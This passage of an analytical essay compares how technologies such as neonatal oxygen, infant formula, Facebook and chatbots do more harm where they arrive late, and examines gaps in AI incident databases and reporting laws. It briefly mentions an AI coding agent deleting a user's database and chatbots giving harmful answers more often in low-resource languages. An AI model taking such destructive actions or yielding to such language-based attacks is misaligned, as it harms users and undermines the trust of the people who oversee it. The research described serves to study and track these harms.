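Shared suppliers can also expose people whom no criminal would have targeted. The municipalities affected by the Arcadia intrusion relied on the company for emergency disaster alerts. A small town's alert system is worth little to a thief, but it used the same supplier as hundreds of other organisations. When attackers locked the systems of another provider, IDC Frontier, they disrupted 495 corporate and municipal clients. One client, the frozen-food distributor Nissui, had to stop shipments to 1,200 businesses that had no say in IDC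 Frontier's security.

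## Why the same technology can do more harm where it arrives late

Cheap attack tools probably did so much damage in Japan partly because many systems there had weak defences. Accidents depend on local conditions too. A company can deliver an AI system to almost any country in a day, but not the safeguards that surround it elsewhere. The hazard rate can therefore be higher where a technology arrives late than where it is already in use. This happened decades ago with oxygen for premature babies and with infant formula.

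### Oxygen and blindness in premature babies

On 14 February 1941 a Boston paediatrician, Stewart Clifford, visited a three-month-old girl born prematurely and realised that she probably could not see. Within a week he found a second blind baby. Silverman, in *The Lesson of Retrolental Fibroplasia*, recounts that by 1945 another Boston doctor, Theodore Terry, had collected data on 117 cases of the disease, now called retinopathy of prematurity. Reedy (2004), in *The discovery of retrolental fibroplasia and the role of oxygen*, reports that cases clustered in the most advanced American nurseries for premature babies.

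Those nurseries could give the most oxygen. In the early 1940s doctors came to believe that a hidden lack of oxygen was damaging premature babies' brains, and manufacturers then built incubators that could keep oxygen levels high around the clock. But a premature baby's retina is still growing blood vessels, and too much oxygen makes the new vessels wither and later grow back abnormally. In the worst cases they bleed and form scars, and the retina detaches from the back of the eye.

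Doctors took about 12 years to find the cause, and proposed more than 50 possible causes in that time. Some evidence suggested that oxygen was not to blame. Charity Hospital in New Orleans had the country's largest premature-baby unit and gave oxygen continuously, yet it had no cases. During a small trial in Washington, some nurses were so sure the babies on less oxygen would die that they secretly turned it on at night. A larger trial, which began in July 1953 and covered nearly 800 babies in 18 hospitals, identified oxygen as the cause. The disease developed in 23% of the babies who received the usual continuous oxygen and in 7% of those who received less. Most hospitals cut back within a year, and the epidemic ended.

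Restricting oxygen probably led to some deaths. Hospitals had no easy way to measure the oxygen in a baby's blood, so some babies now got too little. Kenneth Cross of the London Hospital Medical College later estimated that about 16 babies died for each one whose sight the restrictions saved. His estimate may be too high, because he attributed the whole break in the trend of deaths on the day of birth to the restrictions. Later equipment eased the trade-off between saving sight and saving lives. A blender mixes oxygen with air, and a pulse oximeter, a sensor on the skin, estimates how much oxygen is in the blood.

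Intensive care for newborns then spread to middle-income countries, often without this equipment, and babies there began to go blind. *Characteristics of Infants With Severe Retinopathy of Prematurity* (Gilbert, Fielder and colleagues, 2005) compared 262 babies who had severe disease in three rich countries with 1,091 in ten less developed ones.

| Country | Share of childhood blindness due to the disease | Average birth weight of babies with severe disease |
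|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3% | 737 g |
| United States | 13% | 763 g |
| Argentina | 60% (one province) | 1,051 to 1,527 g |
| Cuba | 39% (two provinces) | 1,285 g |
| Peru | 16% (four cities) | 1,051 g |
| Ecuador | 14% | 1,259 g |
| India | 0.2% | 1,167 to 1,307 g |
| Kenya | 0% | No data |

In rich countries, only extremely small babies still developed severe disease. Elsewhere, it also affected larger, more mature babies, who were more like the American babies affected in the 1940s and 1950s (average weight 1,354 g) than those affected in America at the time. Middle-income countries were repeating the earlier epidemic about 50 years after doctors had discovered how to stop it.

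The poorest countries had almost no cases, because most of their very premature babies died before the disease could develop. The danger was therefore greatest in between, where hospitals could keep a premature baby alive but could not control the oxygen or check the baby's eyes. The percentages exaggerate this pattern somewhat because they are shares of all childhood blindness. Other causes are more common in poor countries, so the disease would make up a smaller share there even if the risk to each baby were the same. Some of the samples are also very small.

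Screening can save a baby's sight because doctors can treat the disease if they find it in time. British guidelines recommended examining babies up to roughly 1,500 grams or 32 weeks of pregnancy. That rule would have missed only one of the 262 babies in the rich countries, but 142 of the 1,091 elsewhere, or 13%. The true share could be higher, since some hospitals there examined only babies who met similar rules and so had little chance of finding the disease in heavier ones.

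Ecuador began screening babies under 1,500 grams for retinopathy of prematurity in 1994. Surgeons then saw several heavier, unscreened babies whose eyes they could not repair. Ecuador raised its limit to about 1,900 grams the next year, and Gilbert and colleagues report no further blindness from failures of screening. *Evaluation of the update for screening for retinopathy of prematurity* notes that rich countries tend to lower their weight limits, to spare babies a stressful examination, while Türkiye and Mexico have had to raise theirs.

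Retinopathy of prematurity is now spreading in sub-Saharan Africa. In the late 1990s, only South Africa and Nigeria had reported blindness from it, according to *Screening for retinopathy of prematurity in South Africa*. Smith, Nakibuuka and colleagues (2026), in *Oxygen blenders for prevention of retinopathy of prematurity are highly cost-effective*, report that more premature babies now survive in Uganda, mostly without access to blended oxygen. They estimate that a blender and an oximeter cost about $1,341 and would prevent severe sight loss in about eight babies over five years, at $169 each. The estimate assumes blending halves the rate of severe disease, as it roughly did in the team's earlier study in Kampala. Even if the equipment worked only a quarter as well, preventing each case would cost under $700.

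So these countries had the warning about oxygen decades before they had the equipment. Even where screening exists, it can fail many babies. *Variations in prevalence of retinopathy of prematurity (ROP) and completeness of screening* reports that up to 46% of the babies who began screening in the Cape Town area did not complete it.

### Infant formula and unclean water

Infant formula companies began losing sales in rich countries in the 1960s, as birth rates fell and more parents came to see breastfeeding as healthier, so they turned to poorer countries. Nestlé, the largest, promoted its formula in maternity hospitals, and critics accused it of using saleswomen in nurses' uniforms. But dirty water or a dirty bottle can contaminate powdered formula. A mother with a reliable tap, kettle and fridge has safeguards she may never think about. LSHTM's *‘Unfit for human consumption’* describes a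 mother in Indonesia preparing formula on the floor of a house where unpredictable electricity makes it hard to boil water or keep milk cold.

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, public-health experts blamed formula for between one million and ten million infant deaths a year, with little data behind either number. *Mortality from Nestlé’s Marketing of Infant Formula in Low and Middle-Income Countries* (Anttila-Hughes, Fernald and colleagues, 2018; results revised January 2025) looked for better evidence. It used Nestlé's annual reports to work out when the company entered the formula market in 18 countries. It then used household surveys from those countries and 20 others, for comparison, with records of infant deaths and more than 2.6 million births.

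The team compared babies born in the five years after Nestlé's arrival with their older siblings, and subtracted the change among siblings in the comparison countries over the same years. Suppose infant deaths rise from 80 to 94 per 1,000 births in a country that Nestlé enters, while they fall from 80 to 75 elsewhere. The estimated effect is 19 per 1,000, because deaths rose by 14 when they would otherwise have fallen by 5. Comparing siblings removes the effect of any family characteristics that stay the same from one birth to the next.

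Infant deaths rose by 19.4 per 1,000 births, or 27%, among families with unclean water. The estimated rise among families with clean water was 3.6 per 1,000, too small to distinguish from zero. The increase was concentrated among mothers with no more than primary schooling, who may have had more trouble following the instructions on the tin.

Formula could have killed babies in two ways, by replacing breast milk or by carrying germs from the water. Losing breast milk should have harmed babies whether or not their water was clean, so the result points to the water. This doesn't show that formula was harmless where water was clean, because the study could not measure illnesses that babies survived. The result also makes other explanations less plausible, because anything else that arrived with Nestlé would have had to kill babies mainly in homes with unclean water. The team found that Nestlé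 chose countries with large populations and higher incomes, and found no sign that infant mortality affected the choice.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The current estimate is 212,000 deaths in 1981, with a 95% confidence interval from 114,000 to 310,000. Changes in method and sample have tripled the total since an earlier version, which used 46 countries and estimated 9.4 deaths per 1,000 births (quoted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*) and about 66,000 deaths in 1981 (Center for Global Development, *Mortality from Nestlé’s Marketing of Infant Formula in Low and Middle-Income Countries*).

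The current effect is also very large. The team's assumptions about the market imply that perhaps a quarter of families used Nestlé's formula. If all the extra deaths were among their babies, the formula must have roughly doubled those babies' risk of dying. That is possible, because in research the team cites, formula-fed babies were about ten times as likely to die of diarrhoea as babies who had only breast milk. The total of 10.9 million deaths from 1960 to 2015 is much weaker evidence, because it relies on the assumption that an effect measured over five years lasted for decades.

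### Facebook in Myanmar

Software can also reach a country before its safeguards do. Most people in Myanmar first went online after 2014, when SIM cards that had cost well over $100 began to sell for about $1.50. In 2017 the army's attacks on the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, drove more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh. Investigators for the UN Human Rights Council reported the following year that people had used Facebook to spread hatred in a country where "for most users Facebook is the Internet". They called the company's response "slow and ineffective".

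Facebook's rules against dehumanising an ethnic group applied in Myanmar as they did everywhere, but enforcing them required people who could read the posts. According to Reuters' *Facebook Says It Was Too Slow to Fight Hate Speech in Myanmar* (2018), the company had only two Burmese speakers reviewing problematic posts in early 2015, and it relied heavily on users to report hate speech because its software struggled with Burmese script. By June 2018, an outside firm had 60 people reviewing reports from Myanmar, and Facebook promised at least 100 language experts by the end of the year (BBC's *Myanmar Rohingya*).

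The UN investigators themselves reported a Facebook post that called a human rights defender a "national traitor" for supposedly helping them. Commenters were calling for his death. Facebook was slow to act on the report, and users shared the post more than 1,000 times.

Nobody yet knows how much violence Facebook caused. The army and nationalist groups had been spreading hatred of the Rohingya by other means for years, and there is no comparison as clean as the one between families with different water. The investigators asked for an independent study and regretted that Facebook could not provide data on hate speech by country. The Myanmar case is therefore strong evidence that a product can arrive without its safeguards, but much weaker evidence of how many people suffered as a result.

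The UN's detailed findings, reprinted in Sri Lanka Brief's *OHCHR Myanmar report*, recommended hiring enough moderators who understand the Myanmar language and its context, and said social media companies should study human rights risks before entering any new market. Facebook (2018) said it had set up a dedicated team for Myanmar and would hire more native speakers. But more staff did not end the problem. About a decade after the campaigns against the Rohingya, Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* identified 612 posts in one year on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok that international law permits or requires governments to restrict.

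### How safe chatbots are in other languages

Chatbots have a similar weakness, because their developers have done most safety work in English. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025), Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that even widely used languages other than English received very little attention.

The gap between languages used to be large. In 2023, Yue Deng and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 harmful questions in different languages. The models were about three times as likely to give a harmful answer in languages with little online text, such as Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, as in languages with a lot.

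More recent tests suggest a smaller gap. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint exercise by government AI safety bodies from countries including Singapore, Japan and Kenya. They tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 with more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages, among them Swahili, Telugu, Farsi and Malay. The models' safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, but the difference depended on the kind of harm. Both models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

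The exercise also compared an AI grader with human reviewers and found that their agreement varied by language. Companies rely on automated grading to test models at scale, so if the grader works poorly in Telugu, a model could get a good safety score in Telugu without being safe.

Accuracy has improved too, but unevenly. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the model scored about 91% in Spanish on a translated multiple-choice test, 88% in Swahili and 81% in Yoruba, a language with tens of millions of speakers in and around Nigeria. For people who act on the answers, errors matter more than correct answers, and GPT-5 made about twice as many errors in Yoruba (19%) as in Spanish (9%).

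Tests like these may also miss some of the difficulty. Many people in Lagos or Nairobi mix English with other languages in a single message, while the test questions are tidy translations. And the tests can't show whether a chatbot will recognize a medical emergency described in everyday slang.

### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

Even a system that works well in the local language can do harm if its user can't tell good advice from bad. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a five-month trial with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. The researchers randomly gave some of them a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp and the rest an ordinary business guide.

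The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable effect on average revenues and profits. But entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the AI adviser, while those who had been doing well may have done over 15% better. If the two groups were equally large and started from the same level, those effects would average out to a gain of about 2.5%, which could easily go undetected in a trial of this size.

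Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. A chatbot might suggest that a struggling café owner cut prices, advertise more and find a cheaper supplier. An experienced owner would probably recognise which of these suits the café, while a less experienced one might cut prices and lose money on every cup. The owner's judgement was a safeguard against bad advice, and it varied widely within one country, which national averages would not have shown.

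The evidence that weak and strong businesses fared differently is stronger than the evidence for why they did. The 2024 version suggested that weaker entrepreneurs asked for help with harder problems, but the published analysis no longer supports that. The study also used GPT-4, which is several generations old. A newer model would probably give better advice, but users would still have to decide what to do with that advice.

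Two later trials in poorer settings had better results. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), by Martín De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank, evaluated a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which secondary students used Microsoft's Copilot, also based on GPT-4, to learn English with teachers in the room. Students randomly offered the programme scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Students who started with better marks gained more, as the stronger Kenyan businesses had, but the weaker students gained too. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the teachers and the additional hours.

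*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) describes the other trial, which took place at 15 clinics in Nairobi run by the company Penda Health. An AI system read clinicians' notes during a visit and showed a red warning if it found a serious problem, but the clinician made every decision. The trial covered 39,849 visits, and independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records. In that sample, clinicians with the system made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients' recovery did not measurably differ. OpenAI, whose model the clinics used, helped run the study, so it had an interest in a good result.

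At first, Penda's clinicians often left red warnings unresolved, and the system helped much more once managers began coaching them. The clinics had a working computer system, supervisors and trained staff, which many clinics in poor countries lack. But unlike oxygen and formula, the new technology in Nairobi was itself a safeguard, because it caught mistakes that people would otherwise have made.

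### What later adopters gain

Later adopters often receive a better product. After Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, the company separated live databases from development ones for other customers too. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots also became much less likely to respond badly in conversations about suicide. People who first use a chatbot in 2027 won't encounter many of the faults that harmed users in 2024.

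Fixes also reach users more easily in software than in medicine. A hospital in Kampala needs a blender for each baby on oxygen, whereas a company can correct a chatbot for every user in an afternoon. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, from October 2026, argues that technology itself is no longer the biggest obstacle, because cloud services have made powerful AI tools cheaper and more widely available. Later adopters can also learn from other people's accidents, as Americans may have done with some of the medicines that Europeans took first.

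These advantages have limits. Developers fix the faults they hear about, mostly from early adopters. A fault that appears only in Yoruba could remain through many updates that improve the system in English. Later adopters may also not get the best version, because people with little money are more likely to use a free or older model, just as Central American banana workers went on using the pesticide DBCP after American regulators had suspended it. The World Bank warns that without reliable infrastructure, well-organised data, skills and capable institutions, access to AI will spread faster than useful adoption.

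### When each effect wins

Better products and weaker safeguards pull the hazard rate in opposite directions. For a failure, it is roughly

hazard rate = faults per use × share of faults that get past the safeguards

Suppose an early adopter's staff catch 95% of an AI system's mistakes, while a later adopter's staff catch 60%.

| | Faults per 1,000 uses | Share that get past safeguards | Harms per 1,000 uses |
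|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopter, first version | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Early adopter, improved version | 2 | 5% | 0.1 |
| Late adopter, first version | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| Late adopter, improved version | 2 | 40% | 0.8 |
| Late adopter, improved version, language with twice as many faults | 4 | 40% | 1.6 |
| Late adopter, improved version with a check that stops half of the remaining faults | 2 | 20% | 0.4 |

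The improved version has a fifth as many faults, yet the late adopter suffers more harm per use than the early adopter did with the first version. The late adopter's safeguards let through eight times as large a share of faults, so the product would need an eighth as many faults to make up for it, or a sixteenth if there is also a language gap. Without that gap, a built-in check that stops half of the remaining faults makes the late adopter slightly safer than the early adopter was at the start.

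The comparison also depends on whether the late adopter is measured against early adopters in the past or today. With the improved version and the built-in check, the late adopter does better than the early adopter once did, but still has four times the hazard rate of an early adopter who now uses the improved version without the check. The babies who went blind in Argentina in the 1990s were in much the same position as American babies in 1950, and far worse off than American babies of their own time.

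The benefit of earlier repairs should outweigh the disadvantages of adopting late when the fault lies in the product and the supplier can correct it for everyone. For example, a coding agent that can no longer access a live database is safer in both Lagos and London. Late adopters are also more likely to benefit if they resemble the people who reported the fault, and if someone would notice if the repair failed.

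A technology will probably do more harm where it arrives late if its safety depends on something users must supply but often lack there, such as clean water, a second doctor or enough experience to ignore bad advice. Improving the formula powder would have done little for a family with a contaminated well, unless Nestlé had also removed the need for the family to supply clean water. Anttila-Hughes and colleagues suggest selling ready-mixed formula or including chlorine tablets in the package. For AI, the equivalent might be a medical chatbot that refers uncertain cases to a nurse by telephone, provided a nurse is available.

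Use can also grow faster than safeguards. A clinic that adds an AI system over two years, training its staff as it goes, can expand its safeguards as use grows. But if a million people get a free chatbot in the same week, much as many people in Myanmar got Facebook soon after their first SIM card, use can rise long before anyone has hired people who speak their language.

Late adopters may have good reason to accept a higher hazard rate, because they may also have more to gain. Many of the babies whom oxygen blinded would have died without intensive care, and a patient with no doctor may be better off with a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time than with no advice. But families who could have breastfed safely had a better alternative to formula mixed with unclean water. Whether to adopt the technology therefore depends on what people would do without it, which can differ between places as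 much as the safeguards do.

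## Which harms are recorded, and where

Very few AI incidents are reported from the places that adopted AI last, even if AI often does more harm where it arrives late. Iradukunda (2026), in *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*, found that from February 2020 to July 2026, African countries averaged about 4.2% of the records in the AI Incident Database and 1.3% of those in the OECD's monitor. Africa has more than 1.5 billion people, about 18% of the world's population. Lower adoption explains part of the difference. Much of the rest is probably due to harms that go unrecorded, because both collections depend on somebody making the harm public.

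### From a fake doctor to a database entry

A video that circulated in Kosovo, apparently faked with AI, showed the cardiologist Spiro Qirko promoting a product for high blood pressure. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists it as number 1452 in the AI Incident Database.

If a woman in Pristina sees the video, buys the product and stops taking her usual tablets, four things have to happen before her case can reach the database.

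A patient has to notice that something is wrong before she can report it. High blood pressure, for example, rarely causes symptoms, so she may feel fine until she has a stroke. Most cases of slow or scattered harm probably go unrecorded because nobody notices them. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises residents of certain postcodes. The pattern goes unnoticed because each applicant sees only their own refusal.

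She then has to connect the harm with AI. If she still believes the cardiologist recommended the product, she will blame him or bad luck. People who have seen few AI-generated videos may find it harder to make the connection, so more cases could go unrecorded at this step in places with low adoption.

The victim then has to tell someone who will make the harm public, such as a journalist, a court or a regulator. Rich victims can hire a lawyer, and famous ones can call a newspaper. Victims who can do neither, or who are ashamed of having believed a fake video, may tell only a relative.

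Finally, an editor has to find the published report. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) examined the 657 incidents that the AI Incident Database held in May 2024. Four named people had submitted about half of them. The outlets that supplied the most reports were British and American, led by The Guardian.

These losses multiply. If 80% of cases pass each of the four steps, 41% reach the database, but if half pass each step, only 6% do. Two places that differ moderately at every step can therefore differ almost sevenfold in the share of cases recorded.

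The Kosovo video probably entered the database because Atherton, who edits it, had been searching Balkan news and fact-checking sites for missed cases. Nine of the 22 scams added between February and April 2026 came from Kosovo, Albania, Croatia and Bulgaria. One of them, a fake of the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić, dated from 2023. Sorting the scams by date of entry would make it look as if criminals had suddenly started targeting the Balkans.

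### Four collections of incidents

Aviation's success in learning from accidents inspired the AI Incident Database, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). But reporting to the database is voluntary, whereas airlines must report accidents. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is a similar public collection with a broader scope. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) gives its size in September 2024.

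The OECD's monitor is largely automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then pick out events in which AI caused harm or plausibly could, and use three of the articles to assign details such as the country. The fourth collection, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI Incident Tracker, adds ratings to the AI Incident Database's reports. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses the tracker's export of 10 June 2026.

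| Collection | Where reports come from | What counts | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Submissions, mostly news articles, which editors review | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | About 1,460 incidents, spring 2026 |
| AIAAIC | Public submissions, which editors review | Incidents and wider controversies, such as misleading marketing | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues, September 2024 |
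| OECD monitor | World news, which language models sort | Actual harms and plausible future ones ("hazards") | About 19,500 incidents and hazards, December 2026 |
| MIT tracker | The AI Incident Database | The same incidents, with ratings of type and severity | 1,498 incidents, June 2026 |

Because the MIT tracker uses the AI Incident Database's reports, it has the same gaps, and agreement between the two is not independent evidence.

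The OECD monitor's size is also misleading. In spring 2026 it had ten times as many entries as the AI Incident Database. Mengesha and colleagues searched both for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots had responded badly to people at risk of suicide or self-harm. The monitor returned 77 matches, but only three separate cases remained after the team removed duplicates and general articles, compared with six in the AI Incident Database.

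Some entries give the wrong location. On 1 December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* contained two entries about a breach of Canadian government networks. One of them combined the breach with a test in which OpenAI's models attacked a simulated network in Britain, and listed the country as the United Kingdom. The same day's entries also included a warning that asset prices might collapse and a plan to put a data centre in space. Late coverage also causes errors, because an article published more than four days after an event is likely to become a separate entry.

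Trends in the hand-edited AI Incident Database are easier to interpret, but its counts aren't final. AI News reports that it had 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. Both figures can still rise as editors add old cases, as Atherton did for the Balkans.

### Which harms get in

More than a third of the incidents in the MIT export involve people using AI maliciously.

| Type of incident | Number | Share |
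|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction, such as overreliance | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 | 2% |

These shares are a poor guide to which harms are most common. A fake video of a film star is easier to record than someone's gradual withdrawal from friends because of a chatbot, since the video has a date, a picture and a victim with a press office. OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million users a week show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Many of them may be fine, but the 42 incidents in the human-computer interaction category probably include at most a tiny fraction of those who aren't.

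Records of harm to children have the same problem. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,331 incidents involving minors, 1,143 of them from the OECD monitor. None of the records contains a child's own account. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation accounted for 447 incidents, and addiction and compulsive use for 79. The team warns that this ranking shows what surfaces in public, because harms such as dependency build up privately and rarely produce a reportable event.

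Jiao and colleagues warn that all three of their sources rely mainly on English-language news and legal reports. They did not record countries, so they can't say where the incidents happened, and they think children in under-reported regions are probably missing. UNICEF estimates that sexual deepfakes victimized at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries in a year, which gives an idea of how many could be missing. Even if each of their 447 incidents had involved a hundred children, the total would be less than 4% of UNICEF's estimate.

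Companies could fill some of these gaps by reporting their own incidents, but they seldom do. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three of the collections into a set of 9,001 incidents and compared 1,901 of them with companies' mandatory filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In half of these cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases, or 1.7%.

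Companies were more likely to disclose risks to their own business than risks to society. They had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as a crash by a car with driver assistance, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. In one case, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, mentioned no such risk in its filings. The law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, so Alphabet has to disclose a harm to Turkish readers only if that harm is likely to cost the company a significant amount of money.

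Disclosure is improving. The share of incidents whose type of risk was undisclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But three quarters of the 9,001 incidents involve no company registered with the SEC, and all of them come from news reports, which disproportionately cover large, English-speaking companies.

### Dividing incidents by users

The country AIAAIC records for an incident can be either where the incident originated or where it had its main effect. Agarwal and Nene counted 424 American entries among the 905 (47%) that AIAAIC held in May 2024. Britain had 59, China 53 and India 21.

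Mengesha and colleagues cite an estimate that about 18% of ChatGPT's users are American. On that basis, the United States had 2.6 times as many recorded incidents as its share of users would predict. By Microsoft's figures, Americans make up closer to 7% of all AI users, which raises the ratio to 6.7.

The difference from India is far larger. Given Microsoft's mid-2025 estimates of 58 million users in the United States and 140 million in India, the United States had 7.3 recorded incidents per million users, about 49 times India's 0.15.

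Americans very probably do not face 49 times the risk of harm from AI. The calculation combines data from different periods, since many of the incidents happened before ChatGPT existed and the user estimates come from a year after the incidents were counted. Nearly a tenth of the incidents involve cars, which can harm people who don't use chatbots. An incident may also be labelled American because the company is American.

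Even with perfect data on users, the ratio would still depend on depth of use, hazard rate and detection probability. If Americans used AI three times as heavily as Indians and the hazard rate were the same in both countries, detection about 16 times as good in the US would produce the ratio of 49. With the same difference in use but a hazard rate three times as high in India, detection 49 times as good in the US would produce the same ratio. The count therefore can't show which country is safer.

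### Records that don't start with the news

Developers can look for harm in their own logs without waiting for anyone to complain. Anthropic found break-ins this way that neither of the affected organisations had detected. Logs also cover users in places with no technology journalists. But developers choose whether to search and what to publish. As of May 2026, Google had not released figures on suicidal conversations in Gemini to compare with OpenAI's, and OpenAI's estimates don't give separate figures for each country. Automated searches may also work less well in languages with little online text, and they can't find victims who never used the product.

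Japan legally requires companies to report breaches, so it could count a surge in attacks within weeks. Kenya and Nigeria also require companies to report serious personal data breaches within 72 hours. But companies can't report breaches they haven't noticed, and few notifications show whether the attacker used AI.

Court records are detailed, and a judge has often tested the claims in them. They are a poor source on harms in under-reported places, because someone has to be able to sue and the court has to publish its decision. Many lawsuits also end in a private settlement.

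Population surveys are the best way to record common harms in places that journalists don't cover. A survey team can visit these places, and it knows how many people it asked, so it can calculate a rate. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys for harms as common as sexual deepfakes. Surveys still miss harms that people don't know about, and they are nearly useless for rare ones. If an AI system seriously injured one person in 100,000, a survey of 2,000 people would have about a 2% chance of finding even one victim.

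### What happened when countries pooled drug reports

After thalidomide, the World Health Organization set up a programme to collect reports of suspected drug reactions. It began in 1968 with ten countries and now has more than 150 members. Doctors can report a reaction without proving that the drug caused it. National centres send the reports to a shared database in Uppsala, Sweden, where researchers look for unusual patterns.

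Drug safety monitors have a method for spotting possible harms without knowing how many people take each drug. If liver failure makes up 1% of all reports but 5% of the reports about one new medicine, that is five times the expected share and a reason to investigate. Editors of AI databases could similarly check whether deleted files make up an unusually large share of the reports about one coding agent. In both cases, a burst of publicity can cause a false alarm.

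Most drug reactions go unreported. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94% of reactions never reached the reporting system. Reporting rates also vary widely between countries. Lise Aagaard and colleagues found that from 2000 to 2009, high-income countries sent the WHO database between 3 and 613 reports a year per million people, while low-income countries sent between 0 and 21.

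By September 2015, 35 African countries had become members, but Hilda Ampadu and colleagues found that they had supplied only 0.88% of all the reports, an even smaller share than Africa's in the OECD's AI monitor. Besides membership, a country needs doctors with time to fill in a form and a national centre with staff to read it.

Reports lead to action, though often slowly. Igho Onakpoya and colleagues examined 462 medicines that at least one country withdrew between 1953 and 2013 because of adverse reactions. Individual case reports were part of the evidence for withdrawing 71% of them, but the median time from the first reported reaction to the first withdrawal was six years. Only 43 of the medicines were withdrawn everywhere, and withdrawal was least likely in Africa. So pooling reports can reveal a danger without protecting people in the countries that report least.

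### Watching a few places closely

In *sentinel surveillance*, health officials pay a few chosen clinics to test patients and report the results regularly, instead of asking every doctor in the country to report. Because the clinics also count the patients who are well, officials can calculate a rate.

The 2009 swine flu virus had been spreading in Mexico, but laboratories first identified it in samples from two children in southern California, because clinics there were testing patients. One child had gone to a clinic taking part in an influenza surveillance project, and the other to a clinic testing a new diagnostic device. Neither was dangerously ill, so without those projects their doctors might well have diagnosed ordinary flu and sent them home.

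Sentinel sites can give a badly wrong total if they aren't typical. For years, India based its estimate of how many people had HIV mainly on tests at selected clinics. In 2007, after adding more sites and a national household survey, it cut its estimate from about 5.7 million to about 2.5 million. The clinics were still useful for showing whether infections were rising or falling at the same sites.

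Officials or researchers could choose some schools, clinics and small firms as sentinel sites in countries that report few AI harms, and have someone review a random sample of their AI-assisted work every month. The trial at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, which included an independent review of patient records, worked somewhat like this. If doctors reviewed all of the trial's nearly 40,000 visits, they would expect to find about 40 cases of a harm that affected one visit in 1,000. They would have only a 4% chance of finding a harm that affected one in a million, so sentinel sites can't replace developers' logs.

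### Who has to report AI incidents

The EU and California both require some developers to report serious incidents. The EU's requirement has applied to developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's law took effect in January 2026.

| | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers of frontier models, the largest general-purpose ones |
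| What they report | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental-rights law | Catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries after a theft of the model or a loss of control, and some dangerous deception by a model |
| Who receives it | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
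| Deadline | 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code of practice, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| What the public learns | No duty to publish reports | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |

The EU's definition is much broader than California's. California's reports would not include the case of a woman whose photograph Grok had altered, because nobody died or was physically injured. The EU's might include it if the altered picture violated laws that protect fundamental rights.

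The EU will also require reports from providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. That would cover many more companies, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. New York's law, which resembles California's, takes effect in January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026. They add that the EU's reports will go to different authorities, none of which has to combine or publish them. A regulator in Kenya may therefore not learn of an EU report about a model that Kenyans use every day.

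Sharing an alert can save lives even when it comes from a country with few resources. In 2022, doctors in The Gambia noticed that children were dying of kidney failure, and that October the WHO issued an alert about contaminated cough syrups. Doctors in Indonesia were already seeing unexplained kidney failure in children. After the alert, Indonesian officials tested for the same contaminants and suspended sales of syrup medicines within about two weeks. By then many children had died, and the country's death toll eventually reached about 200.

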